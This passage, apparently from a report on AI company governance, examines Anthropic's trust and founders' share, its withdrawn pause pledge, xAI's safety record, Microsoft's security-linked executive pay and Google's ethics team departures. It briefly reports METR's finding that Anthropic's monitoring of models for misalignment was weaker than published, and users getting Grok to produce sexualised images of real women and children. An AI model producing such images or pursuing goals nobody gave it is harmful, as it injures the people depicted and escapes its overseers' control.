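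A vacant seat can deprive the trust of its nominal board majority. Jay Kreps, a director whom the trust had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust-elected directors alongside the two Amodeis and an investors' representative. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for at least four months Dario Amodei could decide a vote that split the board evenly, unless he had a conflict of interest.

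### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve collective voting control for the founders before it went public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, a company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google, the largest outside holders that Zinner names, own Class N shares, which normally carry no vote.

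In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that the founders decide together how to vote the founders' share. If a majority cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Issuing new stock does not dilute it, and founders keep their say even if they give away 98% of their own shares. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

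The founders' share is enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Amodeis already had two of those seats, and the third had belonged to investors with preferred shares. The founders therefore gained one seat from investors, while the trust kept its four.

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters and no claim on profits. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to fill the trust's seats, because those seats are not decided by the general vote. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust only if they have the employees' votes.

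Before the listing, investors held the equivalent power. Anthropic said in 2023 that it considered the trust experimental and had included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) discussed this provision in June as a "kill switch".

| Matter | Who decides after the listing |
|---|---|
| Four of the seven directors | The trust, with a further approval for one seat |
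| The other three directors | A general vote, in which the founders' share has 50.1% |
| New trustees | The existing trustees |
| Daily management, including product decisions | Executives, under the board's supervision |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees acting together |
| General votes once fewer than three founders remain | Holders of Class A shares |

One advantage of moving the override from investors to employees is that many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated concern for safety, and they know far more about its conduct than a pension fund's managers do. If the founders tried to disable the trust to rush out a dangerous model, staff could refuse to help.

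But employees are not independent of management in the way auditors must be. Executives control their jobs and promotions, and many employees also own shares. If Anthropic's trust-elected directors dismissed Dario Amodei and his staff sided with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman, the founders and employees could use their votes instead of threatening to resign. The employee vote therefore protects the trust only if staff have more confidence in it than in the founders.

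### Critics of the trust and the company's defence

Critics made this complaint before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post from 2024, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. It also argued that someone could easily write an agreement that unintentionally left the trust powerless in practice. After reading the company's charter, the same critic dropped some of these worries in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but complained that the trust had left several seats unfilled.

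*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who drafted the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as an attempt to adapt ordinary corporate governance to a company whose founders expected AI to become immensely powerful. On this view, a failsafe for overriding the trustees is sensible because the design was untried and there would otherwise be no way to correct trustees who made a serious mistake. That is a fair reason for having a failsafe, but it does not explain why the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, three years after the company began to cite the trust as evidence of its good intentions.

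The listing addressed part of the criticism, because the founders hold a majority of general votes and investors alone can no longer outvote everyone else. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement from several parties. The trust is probably better protected from impatient investors than before, but more vulnerable to the founders, whose decisions it is meant to check.

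A second complaint concerns the trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety, and its record of appointments partly supports this view.

| Trustee | Background when appointed | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
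| Kanika Bahl | Head of a global health charity | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of a charitable group | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
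| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | June 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Only one of the first five trustees remained when Anthropic filed its prospectus, and one of the five seats was empty. Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, served less than nine months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the trust, just as half of the sitting trustees were new.

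As at OpenAI, Anthropic's leaders have served much longer than the people who oversee them. The founders may not have planned this. Matheny and Christiano left when their other work created possible conflicts of interest, and accomplished people have many other commitments. But each trustee who leaves takes knowledge of earlier disagreements with them. Christiano, the only technical alignment researcher to have served on the trust, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and attends the OpenAI company's board meetings without a vote.

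### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has included a Responsible Scaling Officer since its first version in September 2023. The version of October 2024 gave the holder these duties:

- approve decisions to train or release models, based on assessments of their capabilities and safeguards;
- review major contracts for consistency with the policy;
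- oversee the policy's implementation and make sure it has enough resources;
- receive reports of non-compliance, and promptly tell the board about any that pose a material risk of catastrophe;
- propose changes to the policy, together with the chief executive.

The chief executive and the officer jointly made the final judgement on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust. So the officer both made release decisions and checked that they followed the rules. Stelling and colleagues were unsure which role Anthropic intended, but it seems to have intended both.

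The officer was an employee with access to the board, not a board appointee charged with reporting on management. Anthropic's policy sensibly let staff take complaints about the officer to directors. But it did not limit who could dismiss the officer or for what reasons, and it set no minimum term, so a chief executive could in principle give the post to someone more agreeable.

Its first two holders had a different kind of protection, one that no head of OpenAI's Preparedness team had. Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him. Both are co-founders and belong to the company that votes the controlling share. A wealthy founder with a vote in the control of Anthropic has little to fear from displeasing the chief executive.

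Their independence from the company's success is more doubtful. Kaplan owns as much stock as the other founders. He also helps lead the research that produces the models, so he was judging work for which he was partly responsible. Anthropic chose a founder, who had more power to stop a release than an outside hire would have had. But an outsider paid in cash, as some banks have tried to arrange for risk staff, would have had less to gain from a release.

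When Anthropic announced a change of safety officer in 2024, it disclosed that it had broken its own rules in small ways, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. Its decision in May 2025 was more worrying. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to require its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The change may have been reasonable, since defending against such people is very hard. But a safety officer has no firm basis for saying no if the company can edit a standard just before having to meet it.

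### What the founders stand to gain

Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth $19.9 billion. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore have a large stake in the company's value, apart from any salary or bonuses. Other technology companies use special pay awards to tie a chief executive's wealth to the company's value, but founders' shares already do this.

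Each of the seven has also pledged to give away 80% of this equity. A founder who kept the pledge would be left with 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the offer price. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, but only $200 million of that would be on shares the founder meant to keep.

The pledge therefore reduces the personal reward for speed by four-fifths, which is more than most executives have ever offered. Its effect on behaviour is less clear. Two hundred million dollars is still a lot of money, although probably not to someone who will have $4 billion left. The pledge may also strengthen another motive for rushing, because a founder who expects to give the other shares to good causes may want them to be as valuable as possible, reasoning that a higher share price would save lives.

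The pledge also widens the gap between what the founders own and what they control. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. After giving away 80% of that, they would own about 2% but still hold 50.1% of general votes. This voting majority shields them from investors who want faster returns, as the company intended. It also means outside shareholders could not vote them out, even though the founders would bear only about 2% of any fall in the company's value.

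Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the founders' share. Such companies may opt out of Nasdaq's usual requirements for a majority of independent directors and independent oversight of executive pay. The trust's right to elect four directors partly substitutes for these requirements, but this depends on the trust filling its seats promptly.

### The promise to pause and its withdrawal

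In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made an unusual promise to stop training more capable models, or hold back their release, whenever its safeguards failed to keep up with what the models could do. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports fixed rules of this kind.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a third version, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into the second group. In return, it promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

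The company gave several reasons. Tests had given ambiguous results about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slower to regulate AI than the company had hoped in 2023. And some safeguards that very capable models would require, such as security against the best-resourced state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help.

Kaplan, who had taken over as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, defended the removal of the policy's firmest rule. He told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors went ahead (Perrigo, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). The new policy still provided for a delay, but only if the company's leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

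Whether the company was right depends mainly on what would happen after it paused. If rivals carried on, as Rosenbacke and colleagues expect, the world would gain nothing and might lose a developer that publishes its failures. But a pause by a leading developer could do more to persuade governments that the danger was real than anything Anthropic has published. Nobody has tried it, so there is little evidence for either prediction.

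Critics can object without settling that question. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Competition created that disadvantage from the start, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new policy, told *Time* that the change suggested the company was moving into triage because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

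The new reports could still be an improvement in one respect, because Anthropic must regularly explain its reasoning about risk, whereas the old policy mostly required it to say whether a threshold had been reached. But a duty to explain a decision is weaker than a duty to stop, and it works only if someone who reads the explanation can penalize the company for a bad one.

Pausing has since become more expensive. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Several suppliers can also withhold financing if Anthropic misses agreed conditions, although there is no evidence that any has used this to influence its safety decisions. But the roughly $117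 billion that Anthropic kept from its share sale would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate. A delay of a few weeks would therefore not bankrupt the company, though it would hurt its competitive position.

The October prospectus continued in the same direction as the February policy. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too. He also understood Anthropic to be telling investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. On this reading, Anthropic was unusual in telling investors both that slowing down might be necessary and that it could ruin the company.

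### METR's review, a resignation and a public statement

METR's review of one of the new risk reports is the best outside evidence on how Anthropic's safety function performs. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals nobody had given them. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that this was its best guess too, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make models behave well.

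METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect an increase in risk. Anthropic had shown METR examples left out of the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's review reflects both well and badly on Anthropic. A company trying to hide its weaknesses would hardly have shown them to METR and let it publish its verdict. But Anthropic's own staff had written a reassuring report whose conclusion was probably right for reasons that will not last, because the models keep getting more capable. A safety function can be sincere and still judge its employer too generously. Outside reviewers are useful because they don't share that temptation, though they see only what the company agrees to show them.

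Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned the month before. The Center for AI Safety (2026), a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* that he warned of human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He objected to the race to build AI systems as a whole, a broader objection than Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI. It does not show that anyone at Anthropic suppressed a particular finding.

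Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to the public concern in a personal capacity. He put the risk of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Senior safety staff at most companies would not feel free to say this in public, especially two months before a share sale. Hubinger's candour suggests that staff can voice alarming opinions, but it does not show whether they can delay a release.

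Earlier silence among former employees is hard to interpret, as it was at OpenAI. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a longer critique, Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements and stopped after OpenAI's similar practice caused a scandal. Anthropic has said it never tied such clauses to shares that staff had already earned, which made them less coercive than OpenAI's.

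On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the company's withdrawal of its promise to pause.

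Anthropic's answer, in effect, is the reasoning it published for the February change, that a careful company at the frontier does more good than one that has dropped out. The signatures don't show which position is right, and people who want faster development presumably signed for different reasons from those who want a halt. The charge of inconsistency is still strong, because the prospectus contains both the warning and the plan.

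### Founders as their own overseers

The founders have sometimes shown restraint when nobody could force them to. They say they had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting a race. This fits the argument that leaders who expect to stay have more reason to be careful. But Anthropic then had few customers and no large computing bills, and the founders were restraining themselves, so we can't infer from the episode what happens when an overseer disagrees with them.

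Stable leadership did not preserve the policy either. The people who promised in 2023 to pause if necessary were still in charge when the company withdrew the promise. Outsiders might have found the reversal easier to notice and resist under a new chief executive, who would have had to explain abandoning a predecessor's pledge. Founders can present a retreat as a better way to pursue the same mission, and they may sincerely believe it.

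A small group of founders has kept the authority to decide what safety requires. They own the controlling share, two of them sit on the board, and two have held the main safety post. Because the founders value safety research, their control has probably protected it from the sort of neglect that Leike described at OpenAI, but it gives the research little independence from them.

The trust could supply the missing independence, but there is no public case of it using its powers against the founders' wishes. By the standard Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, its power therefore remains unproven. Its members' advice on the February change is not public. OpenAI's board committee, despite its weaknesses, has twice asked for a model to be delayed, so OpenAI has better-documented use of a power to object than Anthropic does, even though its safety teams have been less stable.

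The trust's importance should grow as the founders leave. Once five of the seven have been gone from the founders' company for 90 days, their share lapses, and the trust will still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The trustees will have to supervise a chief executive who did not found the company, relying on whatever habits of disagreeing with management the trust has developed by then.

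## Executive pay targets at SpaceX and Microsoft

Anthropic's founders gain from a rising share price because they own much of the company. Boards can also reward a chief executive for meeting particular goals, and SpaceX and Microsoft do this in very different ways. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became an AI developer in February 2026 when it absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. It has promised Musk an enormous number of shares for achievements that may take decades or never happen. Microsoft, which sells AI products and trains some of its own models, pays its leaders a yearly bonus that depends partly on computer security.

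### Musk's two share awards

Musk's salary was $54,080 in 2025 and has not changed since 2019, according to Fortune (2026). His main compensation is two awards of restricted shares, which he already holds but cannot sell until SpaceX meets certain conditions. The board granted the first in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). The second replaced an award he held at xAI before the merger. Rallies' *SpaceX Grants Musk 1.3B Super-Voting Shares in $175B Compensation for $75B IPO* lists the second award's market-value targets.

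| | First award | Second award |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1 billion | 300 million |
| Value at the planned offer price of $135 | $135 billion | About $40 billion |
| Market-value steps | 15, up to $7.5 trillion | 12, up to $6.6 trillion |
| Other condition | A permanent Mars colony of at least 1 million people | Data centres off Earth with 100 terawatts of capacity |
| Deadline | None | None |

Musk must also stay employed at SpaceX. None of the first award's 15 tranches pays out until the colony exists, even if SpaceX reaches the market-value steps. SpaceX expected to be worth about $1.8 trillion when it went public, so its value would have to more than quadruple to reach the top step. The data centre target is just as remote, since a hundred terawatts is nearly thirty times the world's average electricity consumption.

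None of the conditions concerns AI safety. An accident involving Grok would affect the awards only if it lowered the company's market value and the value was still down when the other conditions were met.

### What Musk's votes mean for an employee who objects

Musk can vote restricted shares that he may never earn, because each one carries ten votes from the day of the grant (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion 'Mars-shot' pay at SpaceX*). Gerut sees control of the company as the awards' real purpose, but the numbers only partly support this view. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the share sale, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that he would have had about 81% without the awards. The awards do more to protect his control in future, if he sells other shares or SpaceX issues new ones.

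According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and his votes decide who fills every seat on the board. SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and plans to use exemptions that come with that status. Anthropic is also a controlled company under those rules, but a trust elects four of its directors.

An xAI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can therefore appeal to Musk or to directors who depend on him for their seats. Those directors could in theory dismiss him, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he could replace them. Nasdaq's exemptions do not cover the audit committee, whose members must still be independent. However, the law requires that committee to hear employees' complaints about accounting but not about dangerous models.

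Outside shareholders have little leverage either. In 2024 a Delaware judge voided Musk's $56 billion pay award at Tesla after a shareholder sued, though Musk won it back on appeal. SpaceX has since moved its legal home to Texas, where a shareholder must own 3% of the company, or $54 billion of stock at a $1.8 trillion valuation, to bring such a claim.

Jay Ritter, a finance professor whom Gerut interviewed, sees no unfairness in this, because investors could read the terms before buying. That is a good argument for investors, but it doesn't cover people whom a faulty AI model might harm, because they never had that choice.

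### Can such distant targets affect daily decisions?

The awards probably have little influence on whether Musk delays a model. Eric Hoffmann, a pay consultant, told Gerut that Musk has "a 0.00% chance" of meeting the Mars and data centre conditions, and SpaceX calls them improbable. Musk's other shares give him a much stronger motive to release products. He holds about 4.3 billion of them, with ten votes each, worth some $580 billion at the planned offer price. A product launch that raised the share price by 1% would make him $5.8 billion richer but bring him no closer to earning the restricted shares.

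Distant goals could still affect where SpaceX puts its money. Semafor reported that the company warned investors it might put its "orbital compute goals" ahead of new work for the US government, which provides a fifth of SpaceX's revenue. That would be costly in the near term, but consistent with the second award. Musk has had other reasons for wanting data centres in space, though, so the award may reflect his existing plans rather than shape them.

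The lack of a deadline also removes one common reason to rush. Musk is about as likely to stay in his job as any chief executive in the industry, so if long tenure made leaders careful, xAI should have been a cautious developer.

### xAI's safety record

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, days after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. They work for competitors, and OpenAI had also been late with a safety report, but xAI had released its most capable model without one. xAI published the report about six weeks after the release.

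Around the start of 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who led safety-related work had left xAI in the preceding weeks, and that Musk had complained about restrictions on the image generator. xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to *The Washington Post*, which limited how much it could test, however independent it was.

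Musk's co-founders at xAI also left quickly. The company began in 2023 with twelve founders, including Musk. Six had left by mid-February 2026, and *Business Insider* reported in March that the last of Musk's co-founders had gone. One co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, resigned in August 2025 to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, but he did not accuse xAI of neglecting safety. Others cited illness or new projects, so these departures are better evidence of instability than of a dispute over safety. They also left Musk with fewer colleagues senior enough to contradict him.

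Former employees told The Verge in February that safety work at xAI was effectively dead and that Musk equated it with censorship. Musk replied publicly that safety is everyone's job and needs no separate department. He goes further than OpenAI in arguing for integration, since OpenAI still employs specialist safety teams. The late reports and the release dates are documented, but the claims about Musk's motives come mostly from anonymous former employees.

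Most of this happened before SpaceX granted either award, so the awards cannot have caused it. Musk's control of xAI, together with the company's late start against OpenAI and Google, is a more likely explanation. SpaceX's finances may now make the problem worse. Semafor reported that Starlink, the satellite internet business, made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025 while the AI arm lost $1.2 billion. A scandal that drove away Grok's customers would therefore do little damage to current profits, although it could hurt SpaceX's share price, which depends on hopes for AI.

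### Why Microsoft tied pay to security

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government, blamed Microsoft's security culture. ITPro noted that almost a year after the breach, Microsoft still could not explain exactly how it had happened. Russian hackers had meanwhile read the email of some Microsoft executives.

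ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft security specialist, said he had spent years warning colleagues about a weakness that Russian hackers later used in a large attack on US agencies. He said managers delayed a fix partly because they feared losing government business. Microsoft replied that it takes such reports seriously and had weighed the risks. If Harris is right, specialists found a danger but could not get product managers to act on it, which is the kind of problem a security bonus for senior leaders ought to help with.

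Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it would link senior leaders' pay to security. In June, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that starting in July, security would determine one-third of the part of each leader's bonus that was based on individual performance.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a smaller bonus for the fiscal year ending in June 2024, before the new rule applied. According to Fortune (2024), he asked the board for the reduction as a mark of personal accountability, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million. His total pay still rose by 63% that year, to $79.1 million, because of his stock awards.

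### How much the security target is worth

The first full results appeared in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). The table gives dollar amounts for Nadella, calculated from the published percentages.

| Part of Nadella's pay, fiscal 2025 | Target | Result | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 117% | $6.14 million |
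| Bonus for security | $0.75 million | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Bonus for product, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Bonus for culture | $0.75 million | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Stock award | $50 million | Depends on three years' results | Not yet settled |

Security accounted for 10% of Nadella's target bonus but only about 1% of his total pay, which Coacci (2025) put at $96.5 million, including more than $84 million in stock. If the directors had given him a zero for security, he would have lost $1.05 million. The cut he requested in 2024 was more than three times the highest possible reward for security, so the directors' discretion has cost him far more than the formal target could.

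The stock award depends on growth in four groups of revenue, adjusted for how Microsoft's shares perform against those of other large companies, and includes no security measure. Growth in Azure, the cloud service that also runs customers' AI software, counts for 35% of the award, or $17.5 million at target. Xbox revenue counts for 15%, or $7.5 million, which is ten times the amount of Nadella's pay that was tied to security.

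The growth targets are also much more exact. Azure and related services had to grow by 36.76% for a full score and grew by 34.58%, which produced a score of 85.52%. Security has no comparable formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that executives will shift effort from security to cloud growth, which pays more and is easier to measure.

Nadella's pay for fiscal 2026 fell about 6%, to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, linked his lower cash bonus to a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue.

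### Does the target strengthen security staff?

Because of the target, security staff in Harris's position can now remind a senior leader that ignoring a warning may affect that leader's bonus. Directors must also discuss each leader's record on security at least once a year. Microsoft says it has devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to repair its defences. But the initiative began in November 2023, months before the change to pay, so the bonus cannot have prompted it. Pressure from the US government, a major customer, probably did more to bring about this work.

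The target's usefulness also depends on who judges whether it was met and what they know. Microsoft's independent directors scored Nadella's performance on the advice of the board's compensation committee. They also considered his evaluation of himself and the company, and the views of his senior executives, who have reasons to rate him favorably because they work for him.

The published reasons for the 140% score mostly describe activities. Besides the number of engineers, Microsoft cites a new security programme for European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals in the US. These may be worthwhile, but shareholders cannot tell from them whether attackers found it harder to break in. In July 2025, weeks after the fiscal year ended, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear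 weapons. The attack suggests that the list of activities revealed little about Microsoft's security, though it does not prove that the directors scored the previous year wrongly, since even excellent defences sometimes fail.

Leaders can improve their scores on a measure like this without lying, by favouring projects that are easy to describe to directors, such as a new named programme, over dull repairs to old software. Counting breaches would be worse in one respect, because leaders would gain whenever their staff failed to find or report one. Microsoft avoided that problem by relying on judgement, but a generous judgement is hard to challenge. All five executives whose pay Microsoft disclosed scored between 140% and 157% of target on the judged part of their bonuses, whereas the company fell slightly short of its revenue target. The directors did give Nadella his lowest category score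 for security, which is a small sign that they were not simply handing out praise.

Turnover among the people who assess Microsoft's security makes this harder. Nadella has been chief executive since 2014 and chairs the board. Carlos Rodriguez, who chaired the compensation committee when it scored the first security results, left the board in December 2025 after four years. Hugh Johnston, chair of the audit committee, leaves in December 2026. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, an outside critic of the company, in January 2025.

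The published pay plan does not give security staff more control over their jobs, budgets or access to the board. The security target gives leaders a modest reason to listen to those staff and a similar reason to make security look good. The directors could make the target more useful by taking their evidence from internal audit, or from security specialists who can speak to them without Nadella present. They could also let a serious failure reduce the much larger stock award.

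It also covers only part of a safety function's work, because protecting customers' data and the company's own models from hackers does not include testing what harm the models could do. Microsoft's reasons for Nadella's culture score mention his promotion of "responsible AI innovation and diffusion", a phrase that combines caution with wider use.

SpaceX's targets have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Nobody could fake a Mars colony of a million people, and it would be hard to keep a company's market value above $7 trillion through misleading reporting. Safety is hard to define as precisely, which may be one reason boards give it little weight in pay.

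### What other companies' bonus plans reward

The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 annual shareholder statements that US listed companies filed in 2026 and found that only 58 companies, or 2%, included AI in executives' incentives (Haggerty, 2026, *AI in Incentive Plans*). Of these, 12% had an explicit AI measure, 60% included AI within broader goals such as modernising the business, and 28% considered it when judging individual performance.

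Most of the 58 companies rewarded executives for adopting AI or building the ability to use it. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social measure with one for AI use, worth about 5% of the annual bonus. A few plans included risk control. One company's goals for an executive included setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks, and a financial firm tied pay partly to progress on AI governance. Both companies also rewarded AI use, so the same executive had reasons to both spread AI and restrain it.

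Pay consultants tend to treat AI measures as a sign of progress. Mercer (2026) looked for them in the filings of 145 large US companies to find out how far adoption had got. Batish and Gordon, in *AI as a Performance Metric*, say such goals are becoming more common as companies expect executives to find efficiencies through AI. Haggerty is more cautious and warns that a deployment target may reward an executive for installing tools that hardly anyone uses. The surveys mostly cover companies that buy AI, so they are only indirect evidence about developers. But they suggest that a developer's board that wanted to reward restraint would find few examples to copy.

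Bonuses also leave little room for such a measure. *What Companies Reward* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) reports that financial goals typically carry 70% to 75% of the weight in annual bonuses that combine them with other goals, and that long-term awards depend even more on financial goals. Microsoft's 70% for Nadella is therefore typical. *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* (Proxypro, 2026) found that the largest US companies were dropping sustainability goals more often than any other kind. It also noted that Airbnb's executives had scored 100% in every non-financial category for 2025, and took this as a sign that the goals were easy to game. Shareholders had little way to tell whether the scores reflected good performance. Airbnb has since gone back to basing annual bonuses only on revenue growth and profit margins.

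## Google and Meta: ethics and integrity teams inside product companies

Executive bonuses directly affect only a few people, but the promotions of thousands of engineers and product managers at large technology companies depend partly on meeting targets such as quarterly revenue or monthly users. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how these targets affect staff who raise ethical problems with AI products. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

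The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Staff with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and the most frightened probably kept quiet. The study does not name the companies, and one of its authors worked at Google.

### What ethics staff told researchers

Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff but had little time for them. Product managers controlled the schedule and the money, and often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive and the launch was close. One former engineer said no vice-president would back the ethics staff if they got in the way of a launch. Reviews at the design stage went better because teams could still change the project.

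Performance targets made it harder to argue for a delay. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement described having to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. Nobody had to show that the feature was safe, so a lack of evidence favoured the launch. Engineers also asked ethics staff for a pass mark on fairness, such as 80% or 85%, but often no number could be justified.

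This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts when a company rewards only the work it can measure. One interviewee had been told that persuading the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a top-level company goal would change everything. Microsoft's experience with security pay suggests the effect might be smaller.

Frequent reorganisations were the third obstacle. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations hurt product teams too, but ethics staff lost more when their contacts moved, because they had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships to get things done. The work also carried personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics programme left because he expected to have to report problems just before launches, with nothing to protect him if he did.

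*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar complaints from 26 earlier interviews with people working on responsible AI. The most common problems included unclear accountability, misaligned incentives and companies that acted only under outside pressure. Participants in a workshop on the findings recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product.

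More recent research suggests that conditions have only partly improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 studies from six years and found progress, but also limited training and uneven support from employers. Interviews and surveys are good evidence of how ethics staff experience pressure but weaker evidence of how that pressure affects products, because researchers rarely see what a company would have released without it.

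### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the harms of systems like those Google was building. In late 2020, they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for complying and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Managers treated this as a resignation and ended her employment immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

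Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. Even if he was right, he had a conflict of interest, because his division was developing the technology the paper criticised.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers. Both companies' confidentiality rules also covered evidence about their own conduct.

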